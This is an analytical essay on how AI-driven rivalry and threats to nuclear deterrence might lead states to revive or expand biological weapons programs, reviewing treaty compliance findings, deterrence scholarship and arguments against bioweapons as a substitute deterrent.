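# How AI-driven instability between states could revive biological weapons programs

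## What state bioweapons programs are, and how AI could affect them indirectly

A state bioweapons program is a government effort to develop, produce or prepare to use disease agents or toxins as weapons. Governments have run such programs since the First World War, nearly always in secret. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), a treaty in force since 1975, bans them for its members.

Most work on artificial intelligence and biological weapons is about whether an AI model could help someone design or make a dangerous pathogen. AI could also raise the risk without helping anyone with the biology. An AI race between great powers, a threat to one side's nuclear forces or a war could lead a government to start a secret bioweapons program or expand an existing one, and could weaken the treaty that bans such programs. If the program worked on contagious agents, an accidental or deliberate release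 could cause a pandemic. Few people have argued for this whole sequence, but many have argued for parts of it.

### Weapons and programs

Cross and Carus, in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, split a biological weapon into two parts: a payload, which is a disease-causing organism or a toxin, and a system for spreading it. The intended victims may be people, livestock or crops. Article I of the BWC bans the payload even without a delivery system, as well as the delivery equipment, whenever a state holds agents or toxins of a type or in an amount that peaceful work cannot justify. Whether a payload is legal therefore depends on its purpose. A flask of anthrax bacteria that is lawful in a vaccine laboratory would be unlawful in a weapons plant, though it would look the same, so disputes about who has a program are often about what the materials are for.

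The U.S. State Department (2025), in its April report on other countries' compliance with arms control treaties, defines a bioweapons program as a leadership-approved effort to acquire, develop, modify, produce or retain biological agents for use, or potential use, as a weapon. It expects to see at least one of these signs: work on agents or dispersal devices for use as weapons, production facilities, training or war plans, or actual use. A country can meet this definition without owning any finished munitions.

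The words "leadership-approved" are a weakness in the definition. Cross and Carus point out that the SS worked on offensive biological weapons against Hitler's explicit orders, and that Rhodesia's political leaders tried hard to distance themselves from an effort in which they were complicit. A definition that requires only an organized government effort covers both cases. It is also more useful for thinking about pandemics, since a pathogen that escapes from a laboratory spreads the same way regardless of who approved the work.

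### Which agents, and whose program

Anthrax can kill people who inhale it, but they do not normally pass it on. Toxins such as ricin and botulinum toxin are poisons made by living things, and they cannot reproduce. An attack with anthrax or a toxin therefore harms only the people exposed to it. Smallpox and pneumonic plague spread from person to person, and only agents that do so could start a pandemic. A pandemic-capable program is a state program that works on agents able to spread this way on a large scale.

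According to Cross and Carus, most state bioweapons programs employed fewer than 100 people and never had an effective weapon. The Soviet program was the main exception. It employed tens of thousands of people, ran for more than six decades and probably produced working munitions. Only the Soviet Union and the United States are known to have developed the means to spread biological agents on a large scale.

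Since the Second World War, the typical program has belonged to an intelligence or security service and has aimed to kill particular people, such as dissidents, journalists and defectors. The assassins used toxins. Cross and Carus know of only one case in which anyone even considered an infectious agent, which makes sense because killing one person doesn't require an epidemic. Not every program fits this pattern, since Rhodesian and South African forces also used biological agents against guerrilla groups. But an assassination program of the usual kind violates the Biological Weapons Convention while adding next to nothing to the risk of a pandemic, so the number of states with bioweapons programs is a poor guide to that risk.

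The Annual Threat Assessment published in March by the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) describes a similar split. Most states with chemical or biological programs have built these weapons for uses such as targeted killings and special operations, while some have in recent years pursued, maintained or expanded large-scale capabilities for the battlefield. But the assessment treats chemical and biological weapons together. Its clearest example of battlefield use is Russia's thousands of chemical attacks on Ukrainian forces since 2022, and the public text doesn't show how much of the "large-scale" activity involves biological weapons.

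### A ban without inspectors

The BWC opened for signature in 1972. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons, and to destroy any they have or divert them to peaceful purposes. The convention has 189 member countries but no independent body to inspect them (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). Since 1987, members have exchanged annual declarations about their biological activities under a political commitment that is not legally binding. More than 110 members submitted declarations for 2024, and dozens did not.

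*Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, from INSS at the US National Defense University, argues that the lack of verification weakens both deterrence and detection. Diplomats know this, and a working group with compliance and verification on its agenda had a ninth session scheduled for August 2026 (CBW Events, 2026). For now, public knowledge of which states have programs comes largely from national intelligence agencies, whose governments have a stake in the answer.

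### Who the United States accuses

The State Department names four countries, with findings of very different strength.

The department puts Russia and North Korea in the top category, judging that each has an offensive program and is violating the BWC. It believes that the Soviet program never closed and that the Russian state absorbed it. It says North Korea has had biological weapons capabilities since at least the 1960s and runs a dedicated national-level program. In its only declaration under the treaty, made in 1990, North Korea said it had nothing to report.

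The finding on Iran is weaker. The department believes that Iran has not given up its intention to research agents and toxins for offensive purposes, and that it could turn legitimate public health work to weapons if its leaders demanded it. The department does not know whether those leaders have given any instruction to keep that option open. The United States believes China had an offensive program from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s and has seen no evidence that Beijing dismantled it. The department is now concerned about Chinese military research on toxins, including marine toxins, but does not say that China has a program today.

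The report covers 2024. According to PolicyRisk's *Annual Report to Congress*, US law calls for a new edition by 15 April each year, but a 2026 edition, if the department has released one, is hard to find. In the shorter, more recent threat assessment of March 2026, the U.S. Intelligence Community judges that China, North Korea and Russia probably keep the knowledge and capability to produce and use traditional pathogens and toxins. All three have pursued pathogens that cause "highly infectious or contagious diseases" in the past, and North Korea still does. The agencies say that Iran had not abandoned its offensive intentions before the US and Israeli campaign of 2026, and that they are watching what has happened since.

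The sentence about North Korea comes close to naming a pandemic-capable program that exists now, but it refers to agents that are highly infectious or contagious, not necessarily both. A disease is highly infectious if a small dose can cause it, and contagious if it spreads from person to person. Tularemia is highly infectious but not contagious. Read strictly, the sentence could be true even if North Korea worked only on agents that could never cause a pandemic.

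The finding about Russia has the most public evidence behind it. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet program had existed, Russia has since made it a crime to disclose information about that program, and the U.S. State Department points to costly renovations at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad that once turned viruses into weapons. This evidence is consistent with either an active weapons program or a secretive state refurbishing a defensive laboratory, and the information that would settle the question is presumably classified.

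Russia rejects the charge. Its Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, has called such claims part of a US propaganda campaign, TASS reported. Russia also accuses the United States of having run military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. In June 2026, the Russian Defense Ministry said that newly declassified American documents had proved this accusation right, according to Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026). A Russian diplomat repeated the accusation at the UN General Assembly's First Committee in October, according to *俄外交部：在五角大楼的支持下 在乌克兰本地研发过生物武器组件* (2026), from the Chinese service of the Russian state agency Sputnik.

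The US Director of National Intelligence released evidence of longstanding American funding for more than 120 laboratories that study pathogens, some of them dangerous, according to RFE/RL's *US Releases Taxpayer-Funded Information On Biolabs In Over 30 Countries, Including Ukraine*. This evidence does not support Russia's allegations of biological weapons work at US-funded laboratories in Ukraine, because funding pathogen research is not a weapons program under the Biological Weapons Convention or the State Department's definition. Ukraine denies ever having developed, produced or stockpiled biological weapons, in a statement carried by Ukrinform's *FM comments on latest claims about “US-funded biolaboratories” in Ukraine*. The UN Security Council was unconvinced by Russia's case and rejected its proposal, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. China has sided with Russia,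 in a joint statement of February 2022 that expressed "serious concerns" about bioweapons activities by the United States and its allies.

Past errors are a reason to be cautious when any government accuses another of having a biological weapons program. Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues summarize the fullest unclassified study in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, a collection of essays from the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Of the 44 countries suspected since 1915, 23 had a program or probably did, three only considered one, and 18 probably never had one, so suspicions were right only about half the time. Intelligence agencies have also underestimated real programs. Cross and Carus note that the Allies overestimated Germany's program in the Second World War but had almost no idea how large Japan's was, and that US agencies grossly underestimated the Soviet program in the last years of the Cold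 War.

A reasonable reading of the public evidence is that Russia and North Korea probably have bioweapons programs of some kind. The evidence does not show whether either program could cause a pandemic, and it leaves open whether Iran or China has a program. An article summarized by CGSR (2026), a research center at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, refers to "persistent problem actors" and describes no general rush to build bioweapons. To raise the risk from governments, AI would have to make those few programs larger or more dangerous, or lead other states to start their own.

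### Direct and indirect routes

AI can raise biological risk directly, by helping someone design, make or release a pathogen, or indirectly, by changing relations between states. The State Department mentions AI only once in its biological findings, and that mention concerns a direct risk. It says China could probably use publicly available AI tools to advance work with weapons applications.

We can sort most cases by asking what would happen to the risk in two hypothetical situations. In the first, AI is useless at biology and everybody knows it. In the second, AI has all its real abilities but has no effect on relations between states.

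| Case | If AI were useless at biology | If AI left relations between states alone | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone uses AI to design a virus | Risk disappears | Risk remains | Direct |
| A state fears that AI will cost it its nuclear deterrent and starts a program | Risk remains | Risk disappears | Indirect |
| A state fears a rival's AI-enabled biology and starts a program | Risk disappears | Risk disappears | Mixed |
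| AI-driven fear starts a program, which then uses AI tools | Program remains but is less capable | Risk disappears | Both |

In the second case, AI affects the weapons program only indirectly. The state fears for its second-strike capability, which is its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. It might worry that a rival's AI will find its submarines or disable its command systems. That fear is unrelated to disease, but it leads the state to build a biological weapon, and its scientists might do so with the methods of 1980.

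The third case is harder to classify as direct or indirect because it depends on both a claim about what AI can do in biology and a frightened government's reaction to it. A state that wrongly believes its rival's models can design new pathogens has the same motive to react as one that is right, which is why the first thought experiment has to stipulate that everybody knows AI is useless for such work. Reports of progress on the direct route can therefore increase the indirect risk, even if they exaggerate that progress.

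In the fourth case, fear caused by AI leads a state to start a program, which later uses AI as a tool. Only the fear is necessary for the program to exist, though without the tool it would perhaps be clumsy.

Because of these overlaps, the indirect and direct shares of engineered pandemic risk can add up to more than 100 percent. The indirect share is the part of the total risk that would disappear if AI did not destabilize relations between states, and it includes all of the last three cases. A direct share defined the same way would include the first case, the third, and some of the fourth. A large indirect share therefore would not mean that the direct routes are safe.

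AI might also calm relations between states. DiNanno (2026), in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, told the US Senate that his department is trying to build an AI system to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. If such a system worked, it would reduce suspicion between governments and offset some of the risk that AI adds.

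### Four links

The indirect argument runs as follows.

1. AI destabilizes relations between states.
2. Some states respond with bioweapons, or the ban on them weakens.
3. The programs that result are of a dangerous kind, which here means pandemic-capable.
4. One of those programs causes a pandemic.

A pandemic results only if every link in the chain holds. As an illustration, if the first link has a 60 percent chance of holding, and the next three have chances of 20, 30 and 10 percent, each assuming the earlier links have held, the chance that all four hold is 0.36 percent, or about one in 280. If the second link's chance were 2 percent instead, the total would fall to about one in 2,800. Certainty about the first link would not make up for that drop, because raising 60 percent to 100 would not even double the total. Being sure that AI will destabilize relations between the great powers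 therefore establishes little about the risk of a pandemic.

The arithmetic simplifies in a few ways. Several states may respond at once, so the second link has to account for how many programs appear and how much existing ones grow. Only activity that AI rivalry adds counts. North Korea's program, for example, is decades older than the current AI race, so only the part of it that AI rivalry adds would count. A weaker ban increases the risk by making a program less politically damaging, but a government still has to decide to have one.

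Published support for the links is uneven. On the link from AI to instability, the U.S. Intelligence Community describes AI as central to the contest for technological leadership between the United States and China, and notes that armies already use it in targeting. This shows rivalry but not instability. On the link from instability to weapons programs, the same agencies expect that countries without weapons of mass destruction may seek them if their region grows more dangerous, if norms weaken, or if they lose faith in their allies. That passage covers nuclear and chemical weapons as much as biological ones and does not mention AI, so the step from AI rivalry to a bioweapons program is an inference. Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane, in the collection by Bertherat and colleagues, come closer to supporting it. They argue that bioweapons could become more attractive as tension rises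 between the United States, China and Russia, though they too are writing about tension in general, not tension caused by AI.

Cross and Carus make the main case against the second link. They think that states have mostly left biological weapons alone because the weapons have little military use, and they observe that recent challenges to the norm have not led to more programs. If they are right, a frightened government would also have to believe that biological weapons could solve its problem before it started a program.

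The history of small programs and toxins is evidence against the third link. Emma Curran and Nir Eyal, also in the Nuclear Threat Initiative collection, go further and argue that a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential is so hard to control that it has no value to a state for attack or deterrence. The fourth link does not require a government to want a pandemic. Yassif, Korol and Kane concede that a global catastrophe generally would not serve states' aims, and they worry instead about an accidental release or a targeted attack that spreads well beyond its target.

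## How AI could make states feel insecure

The argument that AI could cause instability between states depends on what governments fear AI will do to them. Their gravest fear is that it will weaken their nuclear deterrent. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can, might make a rival much richer and its army much stronger. A state that could still destroy the rival's cities with nuclear weapons would have a way to protect itself, but if it thought it was losing that ability, it would have a reason to look for another deterrent.

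### What a nuclear deterrent depends on

Nuclear deterrence rests on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. While both sides have it, attacking first is suicidal, so the size of an arsenal matters less than whether enough of it would survive. On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described how states protect their weapons. The United States spreads its weapons among underground silos, submarines and bombers. Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks that move between hiding places.

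The political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear weapons can protect a weak state from a much stronger one, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by RAND with the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Before 1945, he writes, an intense conflict between major powers was like a wrestling match, decided by size and strength. Between nuclear powers it is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weak state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a strong one. North Korea has 7 percent of the US population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. An AI boom that made the United States several times richer would not change that.

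AI could make states feel insecure by taking away their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe three ways to do this: destroy all of a rival's nuclear forces at once, disable the systems that carry the order to retaliate, or intercept the rival's missiles after launch.

### Destroying every weapon at once

A "splendid first strike" is strategists' term for an attack that leaves the victim unable to retaliate. Submarines are the main obstacle to such a strike because they are hard to find. The ocean is enormous, seawater blocks radar, and the low-frequency sounds that travel far get lost among other noises. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. In the scenario Winter-Levy considers most plausible, AI finds submarines by combining many weak signals, such as sonar, the disturbance a steel hull makes in the magnetic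 field, and faint surface wakes that satellite radar might detect. Underwater drones could supply more data.

Navies can make their submarines harder to find by jamming sensors or by playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater speaker to create a decoy. Russia and China generally keep their submarines near home, where they can guard the surrounding waters. Fearon relays a suggestion to put missile submarines in a large lake, such as Baikal or Superior, where no enemy could hunt them. In a study that Winter-Levy cites, Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

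AI's current strengths are better suited to finding missile trucks. The United States probably has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures to train software on. An attacker wouldn't need to know each truck's exact location, because it could bombard the whole area where the truck might be. If software narrowed that area, the attacker would need fewer warheads. But the trucks' owner can string netting over roads, build fake trucks, drive faster, or move at night and under cloud. These countermeasures are cheap, and a state far behind in AI can use them.

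The attacker also has to destroy every target at the same moment. If there were 100 targets and the attacker had an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying all of them would be only about 37 percent. At 99.9 percent each, it would rise to about 90 percent. That still leaves a one in ten chance that something survives, and a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. In practice, failures would cluster, since a trick that hides one truck would probably hide others. For a given average success rate, clustering makes destroying every target more likely, but the attacker doesn't know the average because nobody can rehearse such an attack.

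This makes a deliberate first strike unlikely, but it is less reassuring to the state that might be struck. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that destroying 90 percent of an arsenal is nearly worthless, because the remaining 10 percent would still be devastating. US government policy has long been based on a different view, called damage limitation, that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A government in Beijing or Moscow that takes this policy seriously has reason to worry about AI that can find most of its weapons, even if not all of them.

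### Cutting off the order to retaliate

The US nuclear command system has more than 150 parts, from satellites that look for the heat of missile launches to airborne command posts. AI might help an attacker track the parts that move. It would do little against bunkers 700 meters underground, which are hard to destroy even when their location is known. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to help an attacker, and also the hardest to assess. Even a temporary failure of the command system could give an attacker time to hunt for submarines and trucks.

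To cause one, hackers would have to enter what are probably a state's best-protected networks and stay there unnoticed. If the victim found them, it might conclude that a nuclear attack was coming. The hackers also couldn't test their software on the real system, and a simulation would be only as good as their knowledge of that system, which is a closely guarded secret. Fearon adds that a worried state can isolate its command systems more rigorously from outside networks and protect the remaining radio messages with printed tables of random codes.

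Retaliation may not require an order. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to launch automatically if it detected that the leadership was gone. Perimeter was a fail-deadly deterrent, a weapon set up to cause catastrophic harm if its owner is destroyed or disabled.

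Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, think that fear of AGI could lead more states to build such systems, or to let more people order a launch. A weaker state might threaten to detonate a hidden nuclear stockpile where it is stored and cause a nuclear winter, which missile defenses could not prevent. They call these strategies extraordinarily dangerous because they risk an accidental or rogue launch. A government willing to go that far might also consider biological versions of these strategies, though Goldstein and Salib discuss only nuclear ones.

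### Intercepting the missiles

Missile defense is the least likely of the three to work. A defender has less than 30 minutes to detect a launch, track possibly hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound, and hit them. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

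AI could improve missile defense by predicting trajectories faster, helping tell warheads from decoys, and perhaps helping engineers design lighter, more agile interceptors. The attacker can respond by adding decoys, which usually cost less than the interceptors needed to stop them, or by using hypersonic missiles that maneuver in flight. It can also run misleading missile tests so that the defender trains its software on bad data. The defender would also have to build the system over several years in full view of the attacker.

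Even a perfect missile defense would not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean by itself. Fearon thinks that worry about US missile defense, including the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, contributed to Russia's decision to develop it. He also raises the possibility of smuggling small nuclear devices into an enemy's country.

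Russia's Poseidon is a useful precedent for the argument about bioweapons because it supports the idea that a government worried about its deterrent will spend money on exotic weapons. But Russia chose another way to deliver a nuclear bomb, not a biological weapon.

### Arms racing and windows of vulnerability

Fearon concludes that mutual vulnerability will survive AGI. To escape it, a state would need a reliable disarming strike or a nearly perfect defense, and he expects neither unless AI can also control minds. Winter-Levy and Lalwani mostly agree, but they stress the downsides of keeping deterrence working. States would build more warheads and decoys, scatter their launchers, and perhaps let lower-ranking officers order a launch in case an attack cut off the leadership. Each step would make the state taking it feel safer and its rivals feel less safe, which is a security dilemma, and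 some steps would make accidents more likely. Fearon concedes that restoring deterrence could create such dangers.

The main threat to this fairly hopeful picture is the speed of AI progress. Winter-Levy compares how fast that progress turns into a military advantage with how fast the threatened state adapts. If the advantage arrives first, the state faces a window of vulnerability, when its weapons are easier to find or disable than before. A similar window opened between the 1960s and the 1980s, when the US Navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines than most people realize. The submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters near Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Even so, the United States never came close to a splendid first strike in those years, and it never tried one.

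An AI window could be harder to notice. Rivals would see a country filling the ocean with sensors or building thousands of interceptors, but they might not see it start using better software on data it already had, so they might not know they needed to adapt. But armed forces usually take much longer to adopt a technology than engineers take to invent it, and to exploit the window, a president would have to stake the country on an untested system. The United States got the bomb before the Soviet Union and did not use it to disarm its rival.

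The technical case for Fearon's conclusion is strong if the defender has time and some warning. Netting and decoys are quick to deploy, so the defender needs less time. For AI to remove a major power's second-strike capability, progress would probably have to be both very fast and hidden, or the defender would have to be unusually slow. Goldstein and Salib are less sure than Fearon and think the question needs much more study by military and AI experts.

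### When leaders believe the threat

A government can feel insecure about an AI breakthrough that never happens. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than how close it really is. If Chinese leaders expected American AI to be able to locate their submarines in two years, they would act on that expectation whether or not such a system could work. Fearon's arguments would reassure them only if they trusted those arguments enough to stake their country's security on them.

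Reporting on AI in the recent US and Israeli war against Iran shows how such a belief could form. Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, thinks news stories almost certainly both exaggerated the importance of AI-driven targeting and frightened America's adversaries. He gives no evidence from inside those governments. Mueller advises whoever leads the race not to oversell what AGI can do, but he acknowledges that companies looking for investors have strong reasons to do so.

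Sarah Kreps also worries about uncertainty, and thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when governments can't tell what their rivals have. Governments can count missile silos by satellite, but much of an AI system's power comes from code and data that outsiders can't inspect, so each side may assume the worst. She recommends moving through this period quickly, with enough openness for governments to follow each other's progress. AGI might then help leaders predict how a rival would react in a crisis.

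Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues that the danger comes from the AI race itself, in which competitors cut corners on safety and security and the balance between them can shift within weeks or months. Cold War governments had years to develop ideas such as mutually assured destruction and to set up ways to talk to each other. With AI, a state might think it had little time to act before a rival could neutralize its deterrent. Brundage also warns of a "flash war," in which automated systems on both sides escalate before people understand what is happening.

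Kreps and Brundage disagree mainly about whether a fast race could be an open one. Kreps admits that a state could put itself at a disadvantage by revealing its progress while its rival hides its own, and that China might prefer secrecy. This is a serious problem for her proposal, which depends on openness most when states have the strongest reasons to avoid it. She also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected computers to outperform people at nearly all valuable computer work by the end of 2027. AI has advanced so quickly since they wrote in 2025 that his timetable now looks closer to the truth. If so, the ambiguous period may be short, but governments will have little time to build trust.

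### Sabotage and preventive attack

A state that fears losing the AI race could try to stop it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, predict that great powers will sabotage any rival project that seems likely to give one country lasting dominance. They reason that such a project threatens everyone else because its owner will either control an overwhelmingly powerful AI or lose control of it. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutually assured destruction. Each side holds back because it expects the other to sabotage its project.

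Hendrycks and colleagues describe sabotage that begins with espionage and escalates to hidden interference, such as corrupting a model during training, then to open cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants, and finally to missile strikes. They think defenders would struggle to prevent this. Nobody can currently protect an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles, and building one underground would take three to five times as long and still leave it open to hackers and disloyal staff.

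These are preventive attacks, which aim to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage. Stuxnet, a computer worm, damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. These precedents make sabotage of AI projects plausible, but they don't show that mutual sabotage would be stable. A nuclear attack is obvious, but the victim of a failed training run may not know whether an attack or a bug caused it. Hendrycks and colleagues see this uncertainty as useful cover, but it could also lead a government to blame a rival for an ordinary technical failure.

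Mueller is more doubtful that fear will lead to attacks. He points out that wars between states have been rare over the past 80 years despite plenty of hostility. He sees no clear reason why deterrence should work less well in disputes about AI, unless leaders come to believe that AI makes the world much more dangerous. China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, steal what it can, and then put the technology to better use. But he thinks small, deniable attacks are harder to deter than large ones, and that any attack a victim can trace will make the attacker look as if it is preparing for war. Even a dispute that stays well short of war could therefore deepen suspicion between the two governments.

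### Nuclear powers with little AI

Most of this literature is about the United States and China, but states that have nuclear weapons and little AI may have more to fear, and Russia is the clearest case. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Charles Ferguson (2026) thinks Russia is in the worst position of any major power. Roughly a million people left Russia within months of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, including many of the country's best technical workers, and it is now far behind in chips, data centers and advanced models. Ferguson thinks the war could leave it with natural resources, nuclear weapons and almost nothing else. He invests in AI companies and is convinced that AI-controlled drones will dominate war, so he may overstate how much being behind in AI weakens Russia, though it seems hard to dispute that Russia is well behind.

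Such a state could lose a great deal even if its nuclear deterrent stayed intact. Nuclear threats are credible only when vital interests are at stake. Goldstein and Salib expect that a country with AGI could win proxy wars against nuclear powers, because nobody would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over a distant ally. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly argue that AI-built weapons could subdue rivals without touching their nuclear forces, such as a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's infrastructure. As its army and economy fell behind, a state like Russia would depend more on the weapons it still had and become more sensitive to any threat to them.

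This kind of insecurity matters for biological weapons because the US State Department accuses two nuclear-armed states, Russia and North Korea, of having offensive programs now. If AI makes their governments more fearful, they may already have the people and laboratories to turn to biological weapons in response. But AI causes only part of Russia's weakness, much of which comes from the war in Ukraine and the emigration that followed. The advice that reassures Fearon also applies to Russia, since a state can build decoys or hide trucks without advanced AI.

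### The United States and China in late 2026

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are competing hard and have started to talk. The Trump administration's stated aim is "global AI dominance." Niall Ferguson argues that China has good reason to feel insecure about this, because it can't make advanced chips cheaply and in large numbers and will probably reach AGI second. Anthropic, a leading US AI company, has said that with tighter export restrictions America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. In spring 2026, Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model that found serious flaws in widely used software, and estimated that others would match it within six to 18 months. Ferguson compares the American lead in AI to the US monopoly on the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949.

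He suggests that China might respond by taking control of trade with Taiwan, where TSMC makes nearly all of the world's most advanced chips. It might not need to invade, because it could start collecting customs duties on the island's imports and dare the United States to intervene. This is informed speculation about what Xi Jinping might reasonably think, and observers disagree about whether China is badly behind in AI. Charles Ferguson believes that China's AI industry is approaching parity with America's and that its drone factories make it the most obvious winner from AI in war. If the Chinese government shared his view, it would have less reason to panic.

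In September 2026, Xi visited Washington. According to the Chinese account, he told Trump that their countries could continue their dialogue on AI and work together to prevent its misuse (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). The two leaders agreed to set up a channel on AI safety while military and trade talks went on (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

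The rest of the visit produced little. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, reports that the two sides extended their trade truce by only two months and left tariffs and technology restrictions for later talks. Pavithran (2026), in *US-China summit*, likewise described a fragile truce with the major disputes unresolved. The result fits Charles Ferguson's prediction in June that the two governments would cooperate on shared problems such as terrorism and accidental war, but would not accept limits on their most advanced AI or let each other inspect it. The new dialogue could still help if it gives officials a way to check alarming rumors, but talks about safety and misuse will not show either government how well its submarines can hide.

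### Which fears are likely

AI progress at roughly its current pace would be enough to cause several kinds of insecurity. Nuclear powers will probably spend more on protecting their arsenals, because the consequences of being wrong are so serious. The United States and China will probably keep suspecting each other of hiding advances and keep spying on each other's AI projects. States that fall behind in AI will probably feel weaker in conventional war. Covert sabotage is also plausible, though open attacks on data centers seem much less likely while both sides can retaliate with nuclear weapons.

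A major power would probably lose its second-strike capability only if AI advanced very fast, over weeks or months, and the country failed to notice or could not respond in time. But a few impressive demonstrations, a secretive rival and a tense crisis might be enough to convince its government, wrongly, that this was about to happen. The government could therefore panic about its deterrent long before AI could threaten it.

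These sources offer the least support for the bioweapons argument on how a frightened government would respond. Nearly all the responses they discuss are nuclear or aimed at AI, such as more warheads, harder-to-find launchers, automatic retaliation, sabotage and talks. Where they mention pathogens, the concern is mostly terrorists or AI that helps someone design a disease. Fearon comes closest to addressing state programs. He thinks that states can have incentives to explore biological weapons, but he is slightly less worried about states than about individuals, small groups and laboratory accidents. A government that used such a weapon would risk retaliation and would have to keep its own population from getting sick.

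## Would a state that lost its deterrent turn to biological weapons?

One reason a state might explore biological weapons is that it no longer trusts its nuclear or conventional forces and wants another way to frighten its rivals.

1. A state believes that its deterrent is failing.
2. It wants another way to threaten harm that its rival would find unacceptable.
3. Biological weapons are cheaper than new nuclear forces and easier to hide.
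4. So the state builds biological weapons.

AI could cause the first step, the loss of a deterrent, if it helps a rival find a state's missiles and submarines, or if the state's leaders believe it soon will. The other steps have little to do with AI, and people have argued about them since the 1940s.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a recent online essay on whether advanced AI could defeat nuclear deterrence, argues that even if a country could intercept every missile, a truly desperate rival could resort to "extreme fail-deadlies." Its examples are a massive salted bomb (a nuclear weapon that spreads extra radioactive fallout) set off on its owner's territory, an engineered bioweapon, and other "uncontainable symmetric weapons," which would hurt their owner along with everyone else.

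This claim is about what a state could do, and the essay gives no reason to think a government would prefer a pathogen to the salted bomb. A nuclear state already has the people and materials for the bomb, and the essay grants that nuclear weapons are efficient and easy to aim.

### Koblentz's case against the "poor man's atomic bomb"

*The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb* (Poor Toulabi, 2021) traces the description of biological weapons as a "poor man's atomic bomb" to the late 1940s. Researchers at SIPRI remarked in the 1970s that they had never heard a "poor man" argue that biological weapons could stand in for nuclear ones. By the 1980s, US officials were using the phrase to warn that as many as two dozen countries, most in the developing world, had or wanted chemical or biological weapons. Hashemi Rafsanjani, then speaker of Iran's parliament, also used it in 1988, but Iraq had been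 attacking Iran with chemical weapons for years. Poor Toulabi thinks he wanted weapons that could answer those attacks in kind rather than a substitute for nuclear weapons.

Koblentz (2015), in *The Myth of Biological Weapons as the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb*, explains why biological weapons would be a poor substitute for a nuclear deterrent. He was replying to Seth Baum, who wanted countries to replace their nuclear arsenals with deterrents that could not cause a nuclear winter. Baum thought non-contagious biological weapons could be one such deterrent, but he excluded contagious agents, the kind that matters most here, because he also wanted to avoid a pandemic.

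Koblentz first points to the uncertain effects of biological weapons. A nuclear explosion destroys a city at once, and its effects are roughly predictable. A disease takes days or weeks to appear, and its effects depend on the environment and on how the pathogen behaves in the people it infects. Governments have little experience with such weapons and can't simulate their effects realistically without experimenting on huge numbers of people. The delay before disease appears is also a problem for a deterrent, because the war could be over before the retaliation took effect.

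The weapon could also hurt the side that used it. In *Asia-Pacific Perspective on Biological Weapons and Nuclear Deterrence in the Pandemic Era*, Pilch and Pomper (2020) describe an apparent Japanese attack with cholera on the Chinese city of Changteh in 1941. The disease spread back to Japan's own troops, causing nearly 10,000 cases and 1,700 deaths. They add that a government might mistake a natural outbreak for an attack. If a state had threatened to release a pathogen, any unusual outbreak in its rival's territory could start a crisis.

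Koblentz also points out that defenses against biological weapons exist. Nothing protects a city from a nuclear explosion, but masks and filters can keep people from inhaling an agent, vaccines can protect them beforehand, and the incubation period gives doctors time to treat them. A state planning to retaliate with disease therefore can't be confident of doing unacceptable damage to a well-prepared enemy. This objection is weaker for engineered pathogens, because existing vaccines and drugs might not work against them. Koblentz also concedes that civilians are more exposed than soldiers.

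His best objection is that a threat deters only people who know about it, and a state with biological weapons has reasons to hide them. The superpowers could show off their missiles during the Cold War because seeing a missile doesn't help anyone survive it. Revealing biological weapons would mean admitting to a treaty violation, and to make the threat credible, the state would have to say something about its agents and how it meant to deliver them, which would help its rival prepare.

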